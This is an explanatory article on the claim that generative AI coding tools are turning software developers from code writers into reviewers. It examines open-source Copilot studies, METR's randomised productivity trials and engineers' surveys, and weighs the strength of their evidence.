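# Generative AI and software developers' shift from writing code to reviewing it

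## The claim that developers will become reviewers, and the terms it uses

Generative AI coding tools use large language models to produce source code, either by continuing what a developer has begun to type or by working from a description in ordinary language. Developers began using them widely after 2021. Almost from the start, tool vendors, academics and developers have made versions of the same prediction, that people who used to write software will spend their time checking software that machines write. They disagree about what to call the new job. The proposed names include "reviewer", "tester", "controller", "orchestrator" and "creative director", which describe different kinds of work at different stages of software development.

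### One code change from request to release

Suppose an online shop rejects postcodes that contain a space, and customers complain. Somebody, often a product manager, describes the problem in a task and assigns it to a developer. The developer finds and reads the code that checks addresses, decides on a fix and writes a few lines. She runs the program on her own machine to check the fix. She may also write an automated test, a short piece of code that enters a postcode with a space and reports an error if the program rejects it. Then she saves her work as a commit, a labelled snapshot in the project's version-control system (the archive that keeps every saved version of the files).

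Nobody else has seen the code yet. To add it to the main code (the copy from which the team builds its product), the developer opens a pull request, which is a bundle of proposed changes for colleagues to review. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) describe the usual next steps in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The author, or a tool that applies simple rules, picks one or more reviewers. The reviewers read the changed lines and comment on them, and the author replies and revises. The reviewers then accept the change, reject it or wait for another round. In many teams, a server meanwhile runs all the project's automated tests on the proposed code. Once the reviewers approve and the tests pass, somebody merges the pull request, which makes the change part of the main code. The team may release the current main code to customers minutes or weeks later.

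The developer reads before she writes, the reviewers read afterwards, and people make four decisions along the way: what to build, how to build it, whether to accept it and when to release it. Newman and colleagues count spreading knowledge and sharing ownership of the code among the goals of review, in addition to catching mistakes. Review grew out of code inspection, an older and heavier procedure with formal meetings and fixed roles. In Newman and colleagues' survey at one large software company in the summer of 2026, the median respondent still reported six to ten hours of reviewing a week. They surveyed only people who had recently commented in the company's code repositories, so the figure for developers in general is probably lower.

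### Reviewing is not testing

Code review means reading another author's proposed change to decide whether to accept it. Testing means running software, or writing checks that run it, to see whether it behaves as required. Each catches mistakes that the other misses. A test will show at once that the new postcode checker crashes on an empty address, which a tired reviewer might overlook. But only a reviewer would notice that the developer has rebuilt a function that already exists elsewhere in the program, or has fixed postcodes when the complaint was about phone numbers, because neither mistake will make a test fail.

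Statements of the claim often combine reviewing and testing. A respondent to a German industry survey, *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026), expected that "AI-generated code must now be understood, reviewed, and tested". Melegati (2026), in *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals in the Generative AI Era*, thinks developers may become testers in particular. He bases this on test-driven development, in which the developer writes a test first and then only enough code to pass it. With a language model, the developer can write the tests and leave the code to the model. *When Code Becomes Abundant* (2026) similarly argues that inspection alone cannot establish that generated code deserves trust, so developers have to rely mostly on tests that run the code.

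Another kind of reading fits neither definition well. A developer who looks over ten lines of code proposed by a tool before keeping them is checking a machine's work, but no pull request exists yet and no colleague takes part. GitHub, the largest site where developers store and share code, has no record of this private reading, so researchers can observe it by watching developers at work but not by counting reviews of pull requests. The earliest evidence for the claim concerned only private reading.

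### Three kinds of tool

An autocomplete tool suggests the next lines while the developer types. Copilot was the first to reach a mass audience. GitHub released it as a free technical preview on 29 June 2021 and as a paid product on 21 June 2022. It ran on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public source code. The developer keeps, edits or ignores each suggestion as it appears, so writing and checking alternate every few seconds.

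An interactive agent writes and edits code in a live session with the developer, and can change several files and run commands between human messages. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is one example. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) compares the Claude Code sessions of the company's staff in February and August 2025. Between those months, the average longest run of actions without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. In a separate analysis of 500,000 coding interactions, Anthropic classed 79% of Claude Code conversations as automation, where the AI performs the task directly, compared with 49% of conversations on its ordinary chat site.

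An autonomous agent takes a task, works alone and returns a finished change, often as a pull request. GitHub released one, the Copilot coding agent, in 2025, and developers merged more than a million of its pull requests within five months. Developers receive an agent's work at the same stage as they would a colleague's, and code review in the strict sense may be the only time a person looks at it.

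Some developers test generated code without reviewing it, as those terms are used above. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for this way of working, in which the developer describes what she wants, runs the result and asks for corrections, often without reading the code line by line.

### Who made the claim, and on what evidence

*Taking Flight with Copilot* (2022), by Bird, Ford and colleagues at GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, made an early version of the claim. The researchers spent about an hour with each of five professional Python developers who had never used Copilot. The developers built a tic-tac-toe game and then a feature to email the researcher when a game ended. The article reports, as an early indicator from these sessions, that developers with AI tools "often spend more time reading and reviewing code than writing". Its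 closing pages drop the "often" and add a forecast that, as AI spread to more tasks, developers would spend more of their time assessing suggestions than doing the work. Bird and colleagues noted that this assumes assessing is quicker than doing, and warned that the assumption might not hold everywhere. Sessions with five first-time users building a small program are weak evidence for a forecast about a profession.

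For *A developer's second brain* (2024), GitHub interviewed 25 US developers, 18 favourable to AI tools and seven sceptical. It divided a complex task into making sense of the problem, deciding, planning and implementing. The interviewees welcomed help with sense-making and planning but wanted to make the decisions themselves. They hesitated to let a tool implement things alone, partly because the tools made too many mistakes and partly because implementing was how they learned and what made them valuable. One asked, "If I'm not writing the code, what am I doing?" GitHub predicted that developers would become "systems thinkers" who specify what software should do, supervise the tools and step in when necessary.

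GitHub's *The new identity of a developer*, from late 2025, draws on interviews with 22 developers, who described themselves as something like "creative directors of code". Many said they spent more time verifying work than generating it, and thought that was the right balance. GitHub interviewed only people who used AI for more than half of their coding and worked with at least four AI tools. Their accounts describe the change as they experienced it, but cannot show how common it is.

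Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. One estimated that their job had shifted "70%+" towards reviewing and revising code and away from writing it. This is only one person's estimate, and Anthropic sells AI coding tools. More than half of the survey respondents said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Anthropic could not tell whether the time its staff saved went into more engineering, reviewing the AI's output or time away from work.

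By 2026 academic and industrial papers had begun to treat the shift as established. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Enterprise Software User Roles* (Unger, Valarini and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the software company SAP, describes a growing body of literature in which the developer goes from "writer of code" to "controller and reviewer". The three works it cites for this are Anthropic's study of its own staff, a 2023 study of how programmers interacted with Copilot, and a 2018 questionnaire on trust in automation, which predates Copilot. The researchers' own 20 interviews and 24-person workshop also pointed towards oversight, prompting and quality assurance. But they picked people with experience of AI or an interest in it, asked them largely about the future, and acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias.

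The literature behind the claim is large, but most of it is weak evidence. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem et al., 2026) reviews 266 sources, 190 of them from outside peer-reviewed venues, and reports the same shift from writing code to directing, supervising and validating it. Of the 146 sources that deal directly with vibe coding, 58 are empirical studies or evaluations of tools. Most of the others are experience reports, position pieces and summaries of other work.

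Surveys of practitioners report expectations more than measurements. One of the 44 respondents in *The Illusion of Relief* (Dasanayake et al., 2026) described the shift as "more defining & reviewing, less actual coding." In the German survey, some respondents expected developers to become coordinators of AI programmers, and one worried that people would be left with only the slow and tedious parts. Their current use of AI was more limited. About 70% used it at least a few times a week to complete code or generate snippets, but only 25% used it that often for testing.

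### Four predictions and three rivals

The claim contains four predictions, and evidence can support one without supporting the others. The first is that developers will spend less time writing code. The second is that they will spend more time reviewing it, so review load (the number of pull requests or hours of reviewing per reviewer) will rise. The third is that teams will produce more, which researchers usually measure as throughput (the number of pull requests or other work items each developer completes in a period). The fourth is that the job will change, both in what employers ask for and in how developers see their role.

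A team's reviewing hours can rise even if nobody writes less code. For example, they double if the team merges twice as many pull requests and spends as long on each review as before. Faster tools also don't necessarily free up time. In remarks that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in August 2025, Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, said that developers who work with agents rarely named time saved as the main benefit and instead talked about taking on more ambitious work.

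The mildest of several rival expectations about these tools is that developers will do more programming, or at least more of the programming they like, because the tools will take over the repetitive parts. GitHub's 2024 report describes developers as happier for this reason. In that case, output would rise and the role would stay much the same.

Others expect developers' work to move earlier, into design and specification. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) predicts that some developers will write specifications and direct agents, while others will keep coding by hand where agents do badly, such as in unfamiliar domains or on hard performance problems. It expects testers to spend their time defining how to check the code before it exists. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, described a similar role for engineers when a user on X asked why a company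 whose AI writes its code was still hiring. He replied that somebody has to prompt the AI, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build, according to The Hans India's *As AI Writes Anthropic's Code, Engineers Redefine Their Role*. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) also describes the engineer as an orchestrator, but it treats checking as the bottleneck, which is closer to the claim that developers will become reviewers.

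The most serious challenge to the claim is the expectation that machines will do the reviewing too. Bird and colleagues thought in 2022 that AI might steer reviewers to the risky parts of a change or comment on it directly. The publisher O'Reilly has since described a team in which five to ten agents examine each pull request in parallel while the human reviewer skims for design problems and assumes that the code works. StrongDM, a software company, instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." By contrast, Newman and colleagues note that the security organisation OWASP and the Debian operating-system project require human review of every pull request. Newman and colleagues consider both sides' visions of the future to be based on folk wisdom so far.

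Two terms from the study of work describe how a changed role can also be a worse one. Role conflict means that one person faces incompatible demands, as when a developer has to merge three of her own pull requests each week (a target that one of Newman and colleagues' interviewees mentioned) and also read all her colleagues' pull requests carefully. Role ambiguity means that a worker lacks clear information about what the job requires, who decides and how others will judge it. For instance, a team might let an agent open pull requests without settling whether the developer who launched it or the colleague who approved its code is responsible for a fault. Melegati suggests that generative AI could cause both, and cites earlier research that associates them with the productivity of development teams. His paper is a research agenda and contains no new data.

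### Comparing adopters with non-adopters

Much of the numerical evidence on these predictions comes from before-and-after comparisons with controls, which economists call event studies or difference-in-differences, depending on the version. Suppose developers who adopt a tool go from 10 merged pull requests a month to 14, while similar developers without it go from 10 to 12. The estimated effect is (14 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 2 pull requests a month, because the other 2 seem to have come from something that affected both groups. The estimate is right only if the adopters' output would have changed by the same amount as the other group's without the tool. Researchers usually check that the two groups followed parallel trends before adoption, which makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. Developers may adopt a tool just as a busy project begins, or a firm may buy it in the same quarter as it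 reorganises its teams, and the estimate then includes the effect of the project or reorganisation. The control group may use some other AI tool, which shrinks the estimate. Where the two groups work together, the non-adopters may have to review the extra code that the adopters produce, which slows them down and makes the tool look better than it is.

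## GitHub Copilot in open-source projects: more coding for some, more reviewing for others

Anyone may read, copy and change the source code of open-source software. Developers build much of it in public on GitHub, where strangers can propose changes to a project by opening pull requests. The project's maintainers, who have permission to alter its main code, decide which to accept. On a popular project they also answer bug reports and sort through requests for new features, which leaves less time for programming.

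GitHub keeps a dated public record of who writes and reviews code in open-source projects, so researchers can compare both activities before and after Copilot became available. Two research teams have done so, and their results seem to contradict each other. One found that developers with free access to Copilot coded more and reviewed less, while the other found that the most active developers wrote less code and reviewed more.

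### Free access for some maintainers

When GitHub began charging $10 a month for Copilot in June 2022, it kept the tool free for maintainers of leading open-source projects. It ranked projects by a formula that it has never published, and maintainers of projects above a cutoff qualified. Developers could find out whether they qualified only by applying.

*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) treats the cut-off as a natural experiment. Projects just inside and just outside it are much alike, and nobody could move a project over the line without knowing the formula. If maintainers on the two sides behave differently, the offer of free Copilot is the most likely reason. The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which fits a line to the outcomes on each side and measures the gap between the lines at the cut-off. They found no bunching of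 developers on the favourable side, and the two groups had similar numbers of followers and similarly old accounts. Two of the five researchers worked for Microsoft and GitHub, and GitHub supplied the usage data and some of the funding.

The team began with weekly records of 187,489 developers from June 2022 to June 2023. It narrowed these to 50,032 who maintained a ranked project and had not used Copilot during the free preview. The main estimates use the 5,521 whose best-ranked project was within 100 places of the cut-off.

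Hoffmann and colleagues sorted each developer's recorded actions into categories and calculated each category's share of that developer's total. Coding meant uploading commits (a "push"), opening pull requests, starting new projects and copying other people's projects to change them. Project management meant reviewing other people's pull requests and doing smaller chores such as labelling, assigning and closing bug reports.

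Maintainers just outside the cut-off devoted 43.4% of their actions to coding and 40.2% to project management. Free access raised the coding share by 5.4 percentage points (a relative increase of 12.4%) and cut the project management share by 10.0 points (a relative decrease of 24.9%). The number of coding actions also rose, and the number of project management actions fell. Reviews of other people's pull requests fell as a share of all actions. The increase in coding's share was about half the size of the drop in project management's, and most of the rest went to "starring", GitHub's version of bookmarking a project.

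These are shares of actions, which can take very different amounts of time. Labelling a bug report and reviewing a thousand-line pull request each count as one action. Eastwood's *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time*, a summary published by the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes the results as shares of time, but Hoffmann and colleagues had no record of the hours developers worked.

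Developers with free access also worked with fewer people. Their average number of collaborators fell by 17 from a baseline of 22, or 79%, though the drop was 49% after the researchers adjusted for differences such as followers and account age. These developers pushed more code and started more projects of their own, but opened slightly fewer pull requests. Developers can push code to their own projects without anyone's approval, so some of the additional code was probably never reviewed. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the drop in collaboration to Copilot answering questions that developers would otherwise have asked each other. Frank Nagle, one of the five researchers, described the change to Eastwood as a "retreat away from teamwork".

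The effects were larger for less established developers. Among those with newer GitHub accounts, the coding share rose by 26.6%, compared with 5.7% among those with older accounts.

These effects seem too large given how few maintainers took up the offer. Free access raised the proportion who used Copilot at any point in the year from 10% to about 16%. If the offer changed behaviour only by getting people to use Copilot, the extra six in every hundred must account for the whole ten-point fall in the average share of project management. Each of them would have had to cut that share by more than 160 percentage points, which is impossible from a starting level of about 40. Hoffmann and colleagues note that they could not see Copilot use through employers' licences, but this would explain the discrepancy only if that use also jumped at the cut-off.

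The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. When the researchers instead compared the two groups' behaviour before and after the launch, the coding share rose by 6.5% and the project management share fell by 14.5%. The main estimates also shrank over time. They peaked at about 10% for coding and 27% for project management in the third quarter after the launch, then settled at roughly 2.5% and 8% in the second year, by which time GitHub had rechecked who qualified.

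### More code for the busiest developers to review

Xu, Medappa and colleagues at Tilburg University in the Netherlands (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied Copilot's free preview, which began in June 2021, when GitHub officially endorsed the tool for only five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. They compared 1,660 open-source projects owned by Microsoft and written mainly in the endorsed languages with a control group of 1,095 Microsoft projects in other languages, such as Java and C#, using monthly data from July 2020 to July 2022. They chose Microsoft because its staff were likely to have early access, but they could not see who used Copilot.

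In projects in the endorsed languages, added lines of code rose by 17.7% relative to the controls, commits by 4.1% and pull requests by 4.3%. Rework also rose, by an average of 2.4% for a given number of pull requests. Xu and colleagues measured rework by counting the commits that developers added after opening a pull request, often because a reviewer had asked for changes. It hardly changed in the first few months, but was about 10% higher ten months after the launch.

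The researchers then ranked 1,699 people, each of whom had contributed to more than three of the projects, by their number of commits in the year before Copilot. They called the most active quarter core contributors and everyone else peripheral. The table shows how activity changed for each quarter of contributors, in percentages converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates. An asterisk marks changes that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

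| Activity before Copilot | Commits | Pull requests opened | Reviews given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +43.5%* | +17.7%* | +1.0% |
| Second quarter | +11.8%* | +7.9% | +1.2% |
| Third quarter | −3.7% | +3.8% | −0.7% |
| Most active quarter (core) | −19%* | +6.7% | +6.5% |

Xu and colleagues argue that Copilot shifts work onto core contributors. It helps people who know a project only slightly write code for it faster, so they send in more pull requests. Their code fits the project less well and needs more correction. Core contributors have to read it and send it back, so they write less code of their own. Before Copilot, the average core contributor made 976 commits and reviewed 166 pull requests a year. Xu and colleagues estimate that Copilot added about ten reviews a year. Core contributors also spread their reviewing over about 5% more projects.

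In one place, the paper reports a much larger fall of 42.9% in core contributors' commits compared with everyone else's. That figure comes from an error in converting the estimate, which corresponds to a fall of about 30%.

The evidence for extra reviewing is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The margin of error on the 6.5% rise runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 14%. Ten extra reviews a year, or one every five weeks, are also very unlikely to have displaced well over 150 commits. Xu and colleagues did not trace whose pull requests the core contributors were reviewing, so they inferred the link between the newcomers' extra code and the experts' extra reviews from two totals.

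Another possible explanation for the fall in core contributors' own code is regression to the mean. The researchers defined the core group as the people with the most commits in a particular year. Some of them had an unusually busy year and would have slowed down afterwards even without Copilot, while some of the least active had a quiet year and would have picked up. This produces the pattern in the commits column, which runs from a large rise among the least active to a large fall among the most active. Comparing the core group with equally busy developers in the control languages would remove the problem, but the model that Xu and colleagues set out does not give core contributors in those languages a separate trend.

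Accounts also differ on who had access to the Copilot preview. Xu and colleagues believe it went mainly to Microsoft and GitHub staff, plus volunteers who maintained popular projects. If so, many of the occasional outside contributors in their explanation could not have used Copilot. Hoffmann and colleagues, however, describe the preview as free to anyone.

### Why both results can hold

Hoffmann and colleagues measured what happens to a maintainer when she gets Copilot. Xu and colleagues measured what happens to contributors when Copilot becomes available across their projects, including to the people who send them code. This difference matters because how much a maintainer has to review depends mostly on the tools other people use.

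Hoffmann and colleagues' result does not rule out a growing review load for maintainers as a group. Comparing maintainers just inside and just outside GitHub's cut-off cannot detect an increase that affects both groups equally, however large it is. For example, if Copilot spread among the strangers who send them code, and maintainers in both groups went from receiving 10 pull requests a month to 12, they would all have more to review, but the difference between the groups would still be zero.

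The two teams also counted different things. Hoffmann and colleagues included reviewing in a broad project management category and reported that category as a share of activity. A developer who goes from 50 coding actions and 10 reviews to 80 coding actions and 12 reviews is reviewing more, but reviewing falls from 17% to 13% of her activity. This can't be the whole explanation, because project management also fell in raw numbers. Xu and colleagues counted reviews separately and measured original code mainly by commits. Their core contributors opened no fewer pull requests than before, so the drop in experienced developers' output appears in commits but not in pull requests.

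Finally, the code in the two studies went to different places. A maintainer who uses Copilot to start small projects of her own creates little work for reviewers and does less reviewing than she would on a large shared project. A peripheral contributor who uses it to send pull requests to someone else's project creates work for that project's maintainers. Both can happen at once, which leaves more of the reviewing to the people who stay with the large projects. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

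*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (Song, Agarwal and Wen, 2024) compared 4,491 projects that adopted Copilot in 2021 or 2022 with a weighted mix of 3,146 that did not. Unlike Xu and colleagues, Song and colleagues had GitHub's own figures for how many of each project's developers used the tool. After adoption, projects merged 5.9% more pull requests, the average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 8%, and each merged pull request attracted 6.5% more comments.

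Core developers in these projects did 5.9% more reviews, so reviewing grew about as fast as merged code. Most of the increase came from a 3.6% rise in the number of core developers taking part, while the average number of reviews per developer rose by only 1.6%. This implies that a project can do noticeably more reviewing without much change in any one person's job, which matters for the prediction that AI will turn developers into reviewers.

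Song and colleagues disagree with Xu and colleagues about who gained. Song and colleagues found that both core and peripheral developers contributed more after adoption, but that the core developers' share of merged pull requests rose by 5.4 percentage points, from an average of 83%. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Song and colleagues count the people who run a project as core, while Xu and colleagues count those with the most past commits. Percentages also explain part of it, because a 43.5% rise among people who rarely contribute may amount to a handful of commits each. These differences don't fully reconcile the two accounts, since Xu and colleagues also found the clearest growth in pull requests among the least active developers. Song and colleagues' version carries more weight because they have usage data. Projects chose when to adopt Copilot, which weakens their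 study, but their results held up when they tested for this in several ways.

The two teams agree more on how newcomers' code was handled. After adoption, peripheral developers' pull requests took longer to merge and drew more discussion, relative to the project's average. Core developers' comments on them were more often about context that the contributor did not know. Song and colleagues found no rise in bug reports per merged pull request, so newcomers' code seems to have taken up more of reviewers' time without introducing more bugs.

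### What an autocomplete tool could not do

All of this evidence describes Copilot before autonomous agents. Xu and colleagues' data end in July 2022 and Song and colleagues' in December 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues extended some estimates to June 2024, but Copilot was purely an autocomplete tool during their main study period. Every pull request still needed a person at a keyboard, who had at least had the chance to see the code before anyone else had to review it. This limited how much faster reviewers' queues could grow.

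Autonomous agents can do more than Copilot could in 2022. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) dates the release of four widely used coding agents to between January and May 2025. The paper covers 9,427 agent-written pull requests from open-source projects. Core and peripheral developers used agents at similar rates overall, but a subset of the peripheral developers used them far more than anyone else. The effects of Copilot in 2022 are therefore a poor guide to firms that now give whole tasks to agents, or to how carefully anyone reads the pull requests that agents open.

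## Where an individual developer's time goes: the METR trial and its follow-up

GitHub's public record shows that a developer uploaded code or reviewed a pull request, but not how long either took. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues timed developers in a randomised trial for METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks, with AI allowed on some and not on others. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

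### How the trial worked

The developers worked on open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, mostly small enough to finish within two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI on each task, allowing it on 136 and forbidding it on 110. Because the same developers did both kinds of task, differences between developers who like AI tools and those who don't can't explain the result, as they might in a comparison of adopters with non-adopters.

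When the researchers allowed AI, the developer could use any tool or none. Most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models in Cursor, a code editor with autocomplete, a chat window and an interactive agent. Each finished task became a pull request, which another developer usually reviewed. Participants recorded how long they worked before the review and how long they spent on changes after it, and the trial compares the totals. For tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the participants' own figures.

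To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers fitted the model

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

where T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if they allowed AI and 0 if they didn't, F is the developer's forecast of the time needed without AI, and ε is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The effect of AI on completion time is e^β − 1, which came to +19%. Simply comparing the average times gives a slowdown of 34%. But the AI group happened to receive slightly harder tasks, judging by the forecasts, and the model corrects for this.

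The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so AI may have slowed these developers only slightly. The trial is much stronger evidence that AI did not speed them up than that it slowed them by exactly 19%. Three quarters of the participants were slower with AI. Becker and colleagues caution against applying the result to small new projects or to people working in unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time. Within the trial, the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task developers knew best.

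### The gap between felt and measured speed

The participants forecast that AI would cut their task time by 24% and later believed it had saved them 20%, but their tasks actually took 19% longer. The researchers also described the trial to outside economists and machine-learning specialists, who were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers overestimated how much AI helped in general, but they could tell which tasks suited it. Their forecasts tracked how long tasks took relative to one another, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to save at least a third of their time.

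One reason may be that working with AI was more pleasant. Domenic Denicola, who maintains jsdom, a project that imitates much of a web browser in JavaScript, completed 19 tasks for the trial and described them on domenic.me. Denicola found that getting an agent to write dozens of similar tests felt like a game and was more engaging than writing them by hand, but didn't think it was faster. Another participant told the researchers that work with AI "felt like less effort". After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, so some may have been willing to work more slowly if the work felt easier.

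The gap matters for the claim that developers will become reviewers because much of the evidence for that claim is developers' own estimates. For example, the Anthropic engineer who put the shift towards reviewing at "70%+" was making the same kind of estimate as the trial's participants, but about a whole job instead of a short list of tasks.

### Writing, prompting, waiting and checking

The researchers had people watch 143 hours of screen recordings and label what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds. Removing broken or unreliable recordings left 84 hours covering 74 tasks. The labels separated writing code, testing and debugging, reading or searching for information, managing files and versions, prompting an AI system, waiting for it, reviewing its output, and idle time.

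With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing output. Their screens were also idle for somewhat more of the time. Ars Technica's *Study finds AI tools made open source software developers 19 percent slower* adds that testing and debugging also took less time, but that the new activities added more time than was saved elsewhere.

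In the 44 usable recordings of tasks that allowed AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. For the task that grows from 100 minutes to 119, that would be about 11 minutes of checking and 5 of waiting. The remaining 103 minutes are still more than the whole task would have taken without AI, even though the developer wrote and searched less. Prompting and idle time presumably made up the difference. This calculation is rough because the labellers started with the shortest recordings, and developers used no AI in about a sixth of the tasks where they could have.

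Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. They rejected the others after reading and often testing them, then tried a new prompt or gave up. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and writing the code without it. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, all said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often made major changes. Ars Technica's article misreports the 44% as the share of code that developers accepted without modification. That share must have been lower, because developers often edited the code they accepted.

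Denicola's agents didn't follow the project's conventions despite many examples in neighbouring folders. When asked for a test that reproduced a user's bug, they sometimes made up something else to test. After much rewording, a prompt might produce three or four good tests in a row before the agent went wrong again, so Denicola had to keep checking. Other developers complained that the AI had no access to the unwritten reasons for odd-looking code, such as a line that exists only to support an old version. Bird and colleagues had warned in 2022 that their forecast of developers assessing more code and writing less depended on assessing being quicker, which it often wasn't for people who could have written the code from memory.

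Checking took up more of the session in an earlier study of Copilot, when it was only an autocomplete tool. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, gave 21 programmers a short task, such as writing a simple statistical model, which took 12 minutes on average. Right afterwards, the programmers watched a recording of their session and labelled each moment with one of 12 activities. They spent 22.4% of the session thinking about or verifying Copilot's suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new functionality. Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3%. All work connected with Copilot, which also included prompting, waiting and putting off checks until later, took 51.5%.

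Programmers often accepted a suggestion before checking it, sometimes to see several lines together. When Mozannar and colleagues included the later check, the average checking time for these suggestions rose from about 3 seconds to 15. Software that records only how long a suggestion stays on the screen misses most of this work.

The fall from 22% in 2022 to 9% in 2025 doesn't mean that checking has become easier. The Copilot tasks were short exercises that involved little besides coding, and the programmers could report what they had been thinking, while METR's labellers could see only the screen. Mozannar and colleagues also didn't have anyone do the tasks without Copilot, so their figures show that checking was a large part of using it, but not whether the programmers finished sooner.

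### The follow-up and why METR had to redesign it

METR began a second trial in August 2025, while agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading among open-source developers. Ten of the original participants and 47 new ones, some from smaller and younger projects, worked on more than 800 tasks. The table compares the results that METR (2026) published in February with those of the first trial. A negative figure means tasks took less time when developers could use AI.

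| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both confidence intervals in the follow-up include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. But METR thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that the true gain was probably larger than these estimates.

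Its main reason is that the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had left out some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

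Even in the first trial, one participant withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, according to the LessWrong post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. Withholding tasks before random assignment doesn't bias the comparison between the remaining tasks, but those tasks cover less of the work developers would normally do with AI. By late 2025, developers were withholding a larger share of that work.

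In the follow-up, some developers also abandoned tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of their no-AI tasks. If developers mostly gave up on the hardest tasks, this would bias the comparison by making the average time without AI look too short and AI seem less useful than it was.

Agents also made the time spent on a task harder to define. Suppose a developer gives a task to an agent, works on something else for an hour while it runs, and then spends 20 minutes reading the result. The task took 80 minutes from start to finish but only 20 minutes of her attention. Participants who worked this way told METR they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

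METR concluded that its data gave only very weak evidence about the size of the gain. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and a return to set tasks that everyone has to do. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would reduce the problem of developers withholding tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

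Some newer work estimates the time savings without a control group. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the work in seven staff members' Claude Code sessions. METR expects this to exaggerate the gain, partly because the sessions leave out everything the staff did without AI. Epoch AI, a research group, applied a similar method to OpenAI's public repository for Codex. It estimated that on a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed, that person's output would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. This suggests that some engineers now produce far more code in a day, but it doesn't show how they divide the day between prompting, reading and writing.

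Developers' estimates have meanwhile risen. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated in retrospect that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when the first trial was under way. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

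### Six months in engineers' own words

METR's trials measured single tasks, while Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, asked about the job as a whole. They sent professional software engineers who used AI tools the same core questions in October 2024 and April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. The engineers rated whether they spent more or less time on six activities when using AI, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more), with 3 meaning about the same. The table gives the average ratings of the 88 people whose answers to this question the researchers could compare.

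| Activity | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Designing | 2.94 | 2.89 |
| Writing code | 2.10 | 1.92 |
| Refactoring (restructuring existing code) | 2.48 | 2.39 |
| Reviewing code | 2.93 | 3.16 |
| Testing | 2.52 | 2.77 |
| Debugging | 2.84 | 2.84 |

By April 2025, 82% of all respondents reported spending less time writing code, and 2% reported more. None of the six changes between October and April is statistically significant on its own. Vella and Blincoe subtracted the average rating for designing, writing and refactoring from the average for reviewing, testing and debugging. The difference grew from 0.26 to 0.53, a statistically significant increase that they describe as a shift from creation to verification.

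The shift is relative because engineers reported spending much less time on creation than they would without AI, but about the same time on verification. The average rating for the three verification activities was 2.92 in April, still just below 3 ("about the same"). Only reviewing had an average above 3, by a small margin.

Vella and Blincoe had expected a larger rise in reviewing. They suggest that engineers may not think of checking AI output as "reviewing" or "testing", and propose a separate category, "supervisory engineering work", for directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. One participant described the job as "Mostly reading the code and directing AI on the right way". Their explanation is plausible, but the questionnaire can't confirm it because it didn't include that category. It also left its six activities undefined, so each participant decided what counted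 as reviewing.

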